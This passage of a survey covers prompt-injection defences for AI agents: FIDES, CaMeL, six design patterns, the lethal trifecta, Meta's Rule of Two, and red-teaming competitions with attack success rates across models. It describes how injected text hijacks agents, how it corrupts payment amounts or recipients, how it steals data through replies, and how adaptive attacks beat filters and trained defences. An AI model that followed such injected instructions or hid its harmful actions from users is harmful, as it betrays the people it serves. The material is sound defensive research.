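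Kolluri and colleagues used their logs to estimate the cost of FIDES compared with an agent that had labels and policies but did not hide any data. With GPT-4o, input rose from about 1,020 tokens to 7,750 on banking tasks and from 4,270 to 8,550 on Workspace tasks. The cost per task rose fourfold in banking, from 0.38 to 1.54 US cents, and by a factor of 1.6 in Workspace. Cost rose less than the token count because much of the input is repeated text, and providers charge less for that.

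These sums are small compared with the damage from a hijacked payment, and neither team had tried hard to reduce them. For most organisations, the tasks the agent can no longer finish will probably matter more than the cost of tokens.

### Asking a person less often

Kolluri and colleagues argue that systems like FIDES are usually evaluated unfairly, because they must finish tasks without human help while being compared with an undefended agent that would be unsafe to run unsupervised. In practice, many products ask the user to approve each consequential action. GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, can read files by itself but needs approval for other tool calls. If labels show that an action is safe, the software can skip the approval request.

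They therefore ran a test with no attacks and counted how many actions would need the user's approval, assuming that the user would approve all of them. They also built a planner, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Prudentia receives the labels and policies in its instructions, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking the policies. The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
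|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

On this measure, the defended agents do better than the ordinary one. Prudentia completed as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with 52 approvals. The result depends on the model, though. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia finished 43% of tasks without approval, compared with 50% for FIDES. It also used more tokens than FIDES.

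Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user whether to trust a piece of data instead of asking about each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. FIDES would open the email and then need approval ten times. Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email, which is called endorsement, and then carry out all ten actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* also uses endorsement, and its agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

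Fewer questions should make users less likely to click "OK" without reading, which was Willison's worry about approvals in 2023. But each endorsement covers more data. A user who endorses the meeting notes because they look normal also endorses the stranger's false address, which the software will then treat as trusted.

### From research to products

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI. His main doubt was about the policies, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. After two decades in application security, he still found permission systems hard to get right.

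In May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES was available as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers label each source of data and state what each tool will accept. Microsoft has also described how to build the method into GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

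Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. A company might set up FIDES correctly and then, months later, add a tool that reads customers' emails. If nobody labels that tool, the planner will treat every email as trusted text and the integrity checks will not flag them. Microsoft has asked developers whether anything without a label should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but forgetting to label a tool would then cause legitimate work to be blocked.

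## Mid to late 2025: a catalogue of restricted designs, and rules for combining permissions

CaMeL and FIDES were built to secure general-purpose agents, which accept almost any request, but both left the agents unable to complete many legitimate tasks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, published a month after the FIDES paper, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed giving up generality instead. They doubted that general-purpose agents could be reliably safe with current language models, and asked which narrower agents designers could already build safely.

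Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger a consequential action, one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tool that could break the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its output must also be safe to pass on, with no link that carries stolen data and no text that would manipulate an agent later. In a post with the same title, Willison (2025) made much the same worst-case assumption as David C, that whoever gets text into the model's input also controls its tool calls.

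The word "impossible" means that a filter that usually works is not enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that restrict agents with this aim. They argue for each pattern by reasoning about its design and report no attack success rates.

### Action-selector

In this pattern, a model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to give customers a link to their last order or send them to the password-change page. The designer can leave blanks in an action for the model to fill in, as in a prepared database query.

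The model never reads web pages or files, so nothing in them can hijack it. A customer can still type something hostile, but the worst result is an action from the designer's list. However, the designer has to think of every useful action in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that a file-sorting assistant built this way would lose most of the benefit of a language model, which is its ability to judge what a file is about.

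### Plan-then-execute

Here the model reads the user's request and chooses a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. It can use the data to fill in the details of later calls, but it can't change the list. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't add another call or change the recipient, because the model took the recipient from the user's request.

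The office assistant's plan has to leave Bob's address blank, so the false one is still filled in. *SPA* (2026) describes the same weakness in a bank transfer. A malicious tool description can also distort the plan itself, since the model reads the descriptions before it plans.

Even a short list of tools may be more powerful than it looks. If an agent plans only to find and move some files, an attacker could still get it to find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the pattern, says the pattern is "no panacea" and describes an extra safeguard that checks the finished plan against fixed policies in software before any of it runs.

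*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested a looser restriction that limits which tools an agent can call but not the order of the calls. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other software may do, and researchers have mathematically verified its code. Alhindi gave each agent only the functions its task needed, and the kernel refused every other call. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 7% of attacked runs, down from 48%. AgentDojo's own tool filter achieved a similar rate of 7.5% with GPT-4o.

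Every attack that still worked used only functions the user's task needed, and about half of them used the function for sending money. Without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58% of legitimate tasks, compared with 68% for an agent with every function. That difference could be chance, since there were only 37 tasks. The 7% is a best case because Alhindi took the list of functions from AgentDojo's model solutions. A designer who has to guess what a task will need would probably allow more functions.

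### Map-reduce

Map-reduce is named after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. Software gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no harmful tools, and asks every model the same narrow question. Ordinary code can then combine the answers using a calculation that one false answer won't distort much. A model with tools can also combine them, but only if software first checks that each answer has a safe form, such as a number.

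Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent could follow instructions in one hostile file and send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The hostile file could still be sent to the accounts department as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by writing a real invoice, and it has no effect on the other files.

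*L3M* (2026) describes a system that handles bug reports in much the same way. A fresh model with no access to files or the network reads a report and answers one question about it. Software converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating anything unexpected as "unclear". The agent that sorts the reports receives only that word, so an attacker who hijacks the model can change only the word.

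The protection weakens as the permitted answers get longer. For an agent that writes software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model turn untrusted documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison doubted this was safe because a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name. By the measure FIDES uses, a choice among three words carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while a 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry almost 180 bits.

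### Context-minimization

This pattern deals with hostile text in the user's request, whether the user wrote it or unknowingly pasted it from an attacker's website. The software deletes the request from the model's input once it has served its purpose. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers, and the software then deletes the request. The model writes its reply with only the offers in its input.

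Hostile text may survive in what the model wrote before the deletion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. An instruction in the patient's message could pass into the summary and affect the explanation. Deleting the summary too would prevent this, but then the explanation could not respond to anything the patient had said. They also suggest a summary with fixed fields and no free text, which could not hold an instruction and would lose little information if the symptoms fit the fields.

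### The six patterns and the meeting notes

The other two patterns are dual LLM, which includes map-reduce as a special case, and code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses. The table applies all six patterns to the request to send Bob his document when a stranger has edited the notes.

| Pattern | Can the assistant do the job? | What the stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Only if the user supplies the address and the title | Nothing, because no model reads the notes |
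| Plan-then-execute | Yes | Change the address, the document and the covering message |
| Map-reduce | In part: it can find the notes that mention Bob, but a yes or no can't carry his address | Make the wrong notes look relevant |
| Dual LLM | Yes | Change the address, the document and any text the quarantined model writes |
| Code-then-execute | Yes | The same as for dual LLM, unless a policy like CaMeL's blocks the email |
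| Context-minimization | No, because the software deletes the request after the search | Distort what the assistant tells the user about the notes |

Every pattern that can finish the job lets the stranger change the job's details. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though this arguably follows the wording of the guiding principle, since the user asked for the email and the stranger's text didn't trigger it.

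### Two of the case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten imaginary products, including a tool that screens CVs, like the recruiter's system that David C described. If one model reads all the CVs together, an applicant can hide text in their own CV that promotes it or discredits the others. To rank candidates by any criteria the recruiter chooses, the researchers settle on map-reduce, in which one model writes the criteria, separate models each score one CV, and the software returns the candidates with the highest scores. For written comparisons, they use the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as one about how many more years of experience one candidate has than another, and quarantined models supply the figures.

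The recruiter loses the open-ended reading that makes a language model attractive for this job, so the tool can't mention an unusual strength that none of the criteria cover. Getting a good template may also take the recruiter a lot of effort. An applicant can still inflate their own score, which doesn't alter anyone else's score but can push another candidate off a shortlist. For the written comparisons, the paper suggests showing which part of a CV supports each figure, which should help the recruiter spot figures that aren't in the visible text.

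The email and calendar assistant is closer to the office assistant. Its user might ask it to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The paper compares user approval, a plan or program written in advance, and the dual LLM pattern, without choosing a single design. According to the paper, the last two options should still handle most requests, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. They would rule out requests where it does, such as "do whatever Bob asked for in the notes".

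This product, however, is harder to secure than the CV tool. If the email comes from an attacker, hidden text in it could make the assistant look up extra confidential information and conceal it in the reply using invisible characters. The user asked for a reply to that person, so the action and the recipient are both correct, and even a careful user who checks the draft could miss the theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every threat.

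### The lethal trifecta

Design patterns are useful to people who write the software around a model. They don't help someone who connects ready-made tools to an assistant, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in the same month. He advised those users never to let an agent combine three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
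- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can tell it to fetch private data and send it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Companies had promptly blocked almost all such attacks that researchers reported, usually by removing the agent's way to send data out. But a user who adds a tool from another supplier may give the agent a new way to do so, and no company is responsible for checking the combination.

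The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to AI systems, encourages this sort of mixing. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. It found 121 that could bring in outside content, 149 that could reach private data and 89 that could send data over the network. Only two could do all three, so someone checking each server separately would rarely find the whole trifecta, even though a user could assemble it from many combinations of servers.

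### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a similar rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts when the model gets a context with none of the earlier text in it. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

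The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that guideline, code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025) had linked to the guideline in *Chromium Docs* because it resembles the trifecta.

Willison's rule covers only the theft of data, while Meta's also covers "changing state", which includes deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose the office assistant can read the meeting notes and the user's files, and can delete files, but can't send anything out. It doesn't have the lethal trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties, and the stranger could make it delete the user's work. Meta also allows the full combination under supervision, whereas Willison tells users to avoid it entirely.

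The normal office assistant, with its email tool, fails both tests. It reads notes that a stranger can edit, opens private files and sends messages. Meta works through the options for a similar email agent, and for the office assistant they would be as follows:

- Remove [A]. The assistant reads only what trusted people have written, so it can't use these notes, and the user has to supply Bob's address and the title.
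- Remove [B]. The assistant can't open the user's files, so it has nothing to send.
- Restrict [C]. The assistant finds the document and drafts the email, but sends it only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft.

Restricting [C] is the only option that lets the assistant do the job from the notes. If Bob is on the list of trusted recipients and the stranger isn't, the software will block the false address even if nobody notices it. This is much simpler than CaMeL's labels. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against assuming that email within an organisation is safe, because an injection could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or to ignore an alert. The list also doesn't stop the assistant from sending Bob the wrong document or a false deadline. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to prevent less serious results of injection,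 such as misinformation in an answer.

An agent can sometimes change its combination of permissions during a session. For instance, it could search the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the agent's context.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because it covered more than theft, but he soon found a problem with its diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private. Making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

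Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can therefore change things only where the changes don't matter much, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This answers the objection, but the rule then depends heavily on what a designer counts as sensitive. A designer who took [B] to mean only private data could let an agent that reads strangers' emails edit the company's public website and think the agent complied with the rule. Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice available.

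Another difficulty is that many people want agents with all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit easily, such as background tasks, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other AI systems may eventually be able to give the approval. That would bring back the problem Willison raised in 2022, that an attacker may be able to fool the checking model too.

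### Splitting the job among several agents

*Fragments* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, passes on Korny Sietsma's advice to split tasks so that no agent has every part of the trifecta. Splitting tasks may not be enough to satisfy either rule, because agents that work together exchange text, and an injection can travel with it.

Alhindi tested this with a team of five agents that paid a small firm's suppliers. One read suppliers' emails, and the others checked invoices, approved payments, made payments and coordinated the work. Each agent satisfied the Rule of Two by itself. Alhindi then traced which agents untrusted text could reach, directly or through other agents, and which agents private data could reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent reached by both can change state or send something out. All the agents except the email reader failed this test.

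In 40 trial runs, a supplier's email contained a planted instruction to change the bank account on file. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the account. No payment went to the new account because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached an agent and no account changed. The experiment covered one team, one attack email and one fairly weak model, so the result of 7 in 40 is weak evidence about other systems. The parser should transfer better to other systems because it doesn't depend on how a model responds to the email. It is also a clear example of the "well-defined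 interfaces" in NIST's 2025 edition. But it works only where a few fixed fields are enough. If a team has to summarise a customer's message, some model must read the whole text, and the designer has to remove either access to private data or the power to act from every agent that the text can reach.

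## October 2025 to 2026: defences tested by attackers who adapt

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues defended their six patterns by reasoning about how each one works. Researchers can test filters, markers and trained resistance more directly, by attacking them and counting the failures. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*).

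Ten of the 12 address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds a protective passage that a program has optimised.
- Training. StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a later and larger version of SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks.
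- Filtering. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra check that depends on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had generally tested against fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker far more help. In their main automated test, a language model wrote candidate attacks, received the defended system's responses, and tried again, up to 800 times per test case. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also received its confidence score, which an outsider would seldom have.

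The table gives their results on 80 of AgentDojo's test cases. The "fixed attack" comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack counts as successful on a case if any of the attempts worked. The utility figures cover all of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
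|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it in three-quarters of cases. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, new attacks on one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap across several models and nearly every defence.

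The trained defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ had held handwritten attacks to a 1% or 2% success rate, but the new attacks worked in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, although its inventors had reported that it missed almost nothing. Of the two jailbreak defences, RPO failed in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in all of them, though these results have little bearing on an agent that reads untrusted text.

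Keeping a defence's design secret may help somewhat, but most attacks on MELON succeeded without that knowledge. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing that MELON was there, and in 95% after learning how it worked.

I would not read the table as showing that the defences do nothing.

PIGuard cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but also stopped the model from completing nearly half the legitimate tasks. Spotlighting barely changed the attacker's success rate against Gemini but cut it from 75% to 47% against GPT-5 Mini, with no loss of utility. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too.

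Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or AgentDojo's tool filter. Both settle which tools the agent may use before it reads any untrusted text, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen cases. They also say that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and they suggest testing them on tasks where the plan depends on the data. Their reason for leaving out CaMeL is sound, but five of the team had helped to design it, so an attack by another team would be more convincing.

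### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, built from AgentDojo tasks, and covered ten models and five defences. Participants could watch the agent's tool calls as it worked, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The human participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both they and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded each time, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the attacker had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

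The share of individual submissions that worked was much lower, and it didn't always fall when a defence was added. Each defended challenge also had an undefended version. MELON reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. With spotlighting, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, though the markers are unlikely to have helped attackers that much. Different people, with different amounts of practice, probably tried the two versions, so small differences between such rates mean little.

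### Thirteen models without their filters

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, ran a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. To test the models themselves, Gray Swan asked developers to switch off any filters that normally sit in front of them, so the results show how well training alone protects them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

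*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved agents that write code, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, participants had to get an agent sorting the user's email to mark an important message about a contract deadline as read.

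To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action. In most scenarios it also had to make the agent's final reply hide what had happened, because users tend to read only that reply. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model usually judged the reply.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model; attacks against it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The smaller Claude models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable at 8.5%.

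The requirement to hide the attack lowers all of these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about half of those. The 16% figure matters more to an organisation worried about a payment it can't reverse, because the money is gone whether or not the agent mentions it. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

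Success also depended on the kind of agent:

| Setting | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Operating a computer | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Writing code | 2.51% | – | – |

Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which resemble the models' safety training data. If so, a model may be less robust in an unusual business system than in the settings its developer trained it on.

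More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a hard science test but had very different attack success rates. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily be due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, but training a model specifically to resist injection did not guarantee a good result. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the competition, taking up to nine successful attacks per scenario on each model. It collected 217 against Meta's SecAlign-70B, which had such training, and 163 against GPT-5, although SecAlign-70B faced fewer scenarios because it couldn't process images.

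Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-turn attack. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real attacker usually knows much less. But the rates average everyone's attempts, including poor ones, so a skilled attacker could do better. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and in a later test Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning than without it.

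Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. Its role probably didn't bias the result, because participants didn't know which model was which and roughly equal numbers attacked most of the models.

### Whether an attack on one model works on another

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models in the competition and two others. Over half worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. On Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% worked. Most of the attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models, so the results favour the stronger ones.

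Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Opus 4.5, but they were the most widely effective, working 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore can't expect to break the best model by practising on a weak, freely available one, but an attack that does break it threatens nearly every other model. One family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

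Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that many models share a weakness, and conclude that training needs to be combined with safeguards in the design of the system around the model. They cite CaMeL and the six patterns as examples of such designs.

### Newer models

Developers have replaced most of these models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and developers now also report injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

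The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

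Claude Fable 5 followed in June. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) puts the success rate of attacks on the model in coding at 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

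In OpenAI's tests, indirect prompt injections, where someone other than the user supplies the hostile text, succeeded more often than direct ones. In August 2026, the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the rate was 3.77%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its indirect success rate of 2.87% is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, if the two tests are comparable.

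Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to resist all the attacks in most existing benchmarks. PromptArmor, a security company, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real ones. It describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single verified success is enough to show that the model was not immune, even though no attacks succeeded on the other benchmarks.

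These rates can't be ranked against one another because they come from different tasks and attackers, and some count single attempts while others allow many. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models again, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both in November 2026.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Cross notes that it let an attacker take data out without the user clicking on anything. Copilot therefore had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

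### The case for defending the model

Despite these failures, there is a strong case for continuing to train models against injection and to put filters around them.

The training works better than it used to. On the same collection of attacks, the success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. In coding, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell by four-fifths between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic also reports better resistance in Sonnet 5. These improvements came with the new models, so nobody had to redesign an agent or remove any of its tools to get them.

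Defences also force attackers to make more attempts, even when the defences eventually fail. The automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests typically needed 14 queries to beat Llama 3.3 70B, and 37 to beat Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training. Against GPT-5 Mini, the typical number of queries rose from 58 with no defence to 110 with MELON. A program that can query the system freely can easily make that many attempts, but it is much harder for a stranger who has to email each one to somebody else's assistant, gets little or no feedback, and may be noticed after a few strange messages. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

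Adding layers also helps, but less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 1% of those that reach it, 0.1% get through, provided the two fail independently. An adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both at once, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several detectors.

The best argument for a resistant model is that designers can't divide some work. When the user tells the office assistant to do whatever Bob asked for in the meeting notes, the assistant has to both read the notes and decide what to do. CaMeL and FIDES block many such requests, so a resistant model may be the main protection available to an organisation that needs this work done. A resistant model also helps in a split design, because the quarantined model still writes summaries that the user will read and may believe.

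### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Attackers hijacked Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, in 0.5% of attempts, or about 60 times in 12,000. But they succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios that counted towards the results (13 of 37).

The success rate of repeated attacks matters even more. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% figure reflects how hard it was to find an attack, but once an attacker has one, the chance that it works on the next user of the same product may be closer to 50%. Willison made this objection to 99% filters in 2022, and these measurements support it.

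Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. Dziemian also warns that 0.5% is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. That would be true if many of those inputs were attacks, but most emails and web pages are harmless. The number of hijackings therefore depends on how many people attempt them, which a company can't control and may not know.

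A test can show that a defence fails, but passing one doesn't prove that the defence will hold against an attack nobody has tried. A robust model makes it unlikely that a stranger's first edit to the meeting notes will get the user's files deleted. If none of the assistant's tools can delete files, the stranger can't get them deleted through the assistant, however many times they edit the notes.

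## 2026: what split permissions do not stop

Taking the deletion tool away from the office assistant protects the user's files, but the stranger who edits the meeting notes may want something else. A design that separates untrusted text from permissions can have three aims:

- No added actions. The stranger can't make the assistant delete a file or send an extra email.
- No attacker-chosen values in an action. The stranger can't decide who receives Bob's document, or which document he receives.
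- No false content in an answer. The stranger can't put a wrong deadline in a summary that the user will read.

The dual LLM pattern achieves only the first aim, because Bob's address and everything the assistant tells the user about the notes still come from the notes. CaMeL and FIDES can also stop an email to a false address if their policies check where the address came from, but neither can detect a false deadline.

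### Attacks on the details of a task

In most injection tests, the attacker tries to make an agent do something extra. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, wrote 90 cases in which the attacker instead corrupts something the agent already has to do. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists the authorised refund as $1,074.99, and the attack succeeds if the agent pays that amount.

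The table gives averages over five models. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the harmful change occurred.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a model writes | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| A filter from a system called DRIFT, which removes suspicious text from tool results | 6.6% | 98.0% |
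| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped because the task needs the refund tool and only the amount is wrong. It blocked 8 of 116 corrupted calls for the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely. CaMeL stopped nearly everything because the policies they wrote for it required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. But it finished very few of the legitimate tasks, which also left fewer payments for an attacker to corrupt.

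The filter looks like the best compromise, though attacks that misstated a fact still succeeded against it 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue. The researchers reworded some attacks to evade a separate detector but did not adapt any to this filter, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

Zhang and colleagues define injection by the writer's authority rather than the text's wording. Text is an attack if its writer uses it to try to decide something they have no right to decide. For example, a buyer may say why they want a refund but may not set the amount. A lie about the reason is misinformation, not injection, and catching it usually takes independent evidence.

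By this test, the false address in the meeting notes could be either. If the user has told the assistant to take Bob's address from the notes, nothing in the system contradicts the false one. If the company requires addresses to come from its staff directory, the stranger is trying to override the directory, and ordinary software can prevent that by looking Bob up there. A designer can prevent many of these attacks by deciding which source may supply each important value. This won't help if Bob is a new client who isn't in any directory.

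### A machine-checked definition of a leak

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, uses proofs instead of tests. The researchers modelled 25 small agents and worked out whether an injection could leak the user's data in each one. They verified the results with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

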